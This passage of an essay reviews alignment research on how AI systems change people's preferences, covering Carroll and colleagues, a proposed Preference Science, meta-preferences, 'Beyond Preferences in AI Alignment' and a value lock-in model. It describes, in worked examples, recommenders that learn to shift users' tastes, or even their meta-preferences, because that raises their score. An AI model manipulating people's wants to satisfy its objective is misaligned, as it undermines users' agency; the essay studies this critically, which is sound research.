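It may also have been right to leave preference change until later. Learning one fixed reward function was already hard, as shown by the agents that failed at Montezuma's Revenge, and a method that cannot learn fixed preferences is unlikely to learn changing ones. Assuming fixed preferences was also reasonable for many early uses, such as learning a route from two weeks of trips or a backflip from an hour of judgments. Since Carroll and colleagues found fault with all eight objectives even when they assumed perfect knowledge of how a person changes, researchers who had started with the harder problem in 2000 might have made little progress on either.

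Researchers outside AI safety were meanwhile studying changing preferences, so machine learning as a whole did not ignore the subject. In 2016 Rafailidis and Nanopoulos published a model of how recommender users' preferences develop. Ad-placement researchers used contextual bandits to study systems whose choices affect their own later data. In 2022 Curmei and colleagues proposed models of preference change based on psychology, and Hazrati and Ricci examined how recommenders alter the distribution of users' choices.

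Carroll and colleagues cite most of this work but say that little of it addresses what a system should optimise when preferences change. It mostly describes the changes or adopts a particular answer for its own setting. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), for example, suggest aiming to keep preferences stationary, which turns the assumption of fixed preferences into a goal. A recommender that achieved this would still influence any user whose tastes would otherwise have changed.

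Fixed preferences are easier to defend as a first step in laboratory experiments than in products people use every day. Carroll and colleagues argue that leaving influence out of a model does not prevent it. They compare the assumption that it does to the idea that an algorithm must be fair if it never sees sensitive information. A lender that deletes applicants' race but keeps their postcodes may still discriminate by race. Similarly, a recommender with no variable for its users' tastes can still learn to change them if that raises its score.

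### A science of preference change

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) propose a new field, Preference Science, to study how AI systems change what people want. They regard preference change as an externality of systems that change behaviour, a side effect that the systems' objectives leave out. They distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, and offer a preliminary framework for how preferences change.

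They also stress meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's preferences and about how those should change. These could help with Bob and Diana. Carroll and colleagues' model lets people score what the AI does, but gives them no direct way to score becoming a different person. If we added one, Diana, who would like to become someone who enjoys exercise, might score that change 50. Bob, who is horrified at the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, might score his −200. Without these scores, influence totals 100 over three steps in both cases, and inaction totals 30. With them, influence totals 150 for Diana and −100 for Bob, so the system nudges her and leaves him alone.

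A one-off penalty doesn't protect Bob if the system plans far enough ahead, though. Over five steps, influencing Bob scores −100 + 400 − 200 = 100, while inaction scores 50. Bob is safe only if his objection works as a veto that later rewards cannot outweigh. A veto would bring back the risk of lock-in, because people cannot approve changes they have not imagined. The system might also score higher by changing Bob's meta-preferences first.

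Psychologists could test parts of this programme by measuring whether a recommender changes users' tastes and whether the users had wanted to change. But measurement alone would not show which changes are permissible and which are manipulative.

### Looking beyond preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object to the larger theory that includes the assumption of fixed preferences. On that theory, an AI system is aligned with one person if it maximises the satisfaction of her preferences, and with many people if it does so for their combined preferences. Supporters of the theory already admit that it has difficulty with preference change, anti-social preferences and combining different people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that nobody can deal with these difficulties properly while treating preferences as basic. Critics had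 made similar arguments before, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues thought the dominant practice of alignment did not yet reflect those debates.

They would instead have the people affected negotiate standards suited to a system's social role, such as that of an assistant, and align the system with those standards. This could help with Alice, because a good human assistant would neither obey her first instruction forever nor drop it as soon as she seemed hungry, and a written standard could describe something in between. Engineers could test whether a system follows such a standard, but they could not test in the same way whether the standard is good.

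Negotiated standards can change too. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) discusses a related proposal by Gabriel and Keeling (2025) to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process. The paper objects that this replaces the search for the right values with the search for a fair process, and warns that deploying AI may change the target of alignment. For example, people who talk to AI systems every day may come to accept more independent action by those systems, and would then presumably negotiate looser standards for them.

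### Two proposals from 2026

Kanwal and Tran hold that people construct their preferences partly through their interactions with AI, so a system trained on a snapshot of those preferences may misrepresent people's longer-term commitments. They also describe preferences as layered. For example, Alice wants fast food tonight but also wants to be healthy over the coming years, and it isn't obvious which preference an assistant should follow.

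One argument is that a measure of satisfied preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets agreement by shaping what they want. Suppose two meal planners both satisfy 90% of their users, one by finding dishes they already liked and the other by getting them used to whatever is cheapest. An experimenter could tell the planners apart by comparing their users with a similar group that had no planner, but she would also need a measure of agency, which is harder to agree on than a measure of satisfaction.

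The mathematical model of Tomašev and colleagues is easier to test. They use it to warn of value lock-in when the AI does not adapt. A simplified version of their equations, for one person without neighbours, shows how this can happen. Suppose her values would move one unit a year without an assistant. Each year the assistant pulls them back by a fraction α of the gap between her values and its record of them, while the record closes a fraction λ of the same gap. In the long run,

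$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{\alpha+\lambda},\qquad \text{yearly change in her values}=\frac{\lambda}{\alpha+\lambda}.$$

Suppose α is 0.05. If the record never updates (λ = 0), the gap grows towards 20 units and her values eventually stop moving. If λ is 0.1, the gap settles at about 6.7 units and her values keep moving at two thirds of their former speed. Updating the record therefore prevents complete lock-in but leaves some of the assistant's influence in place.

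The model makes the testable prediction that people whose assistants rely on old records will change more slowly than similar people without an assistant. Tomašev and colleagues recommend such models as a quick way to test hypotheses before running larger, more expensive simulations with AI agents.

The calls for change come from a fairly small group of researchers. Matija Franklin co-wrote the 2022 call for a Preference Science, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, and the 2026 paper with Tomašev. Hal Ashton also worked on the 2022 call and *Beyond Preferences*, and Carroll worked on *Beyond Preferences* and the DR-MDP paper.
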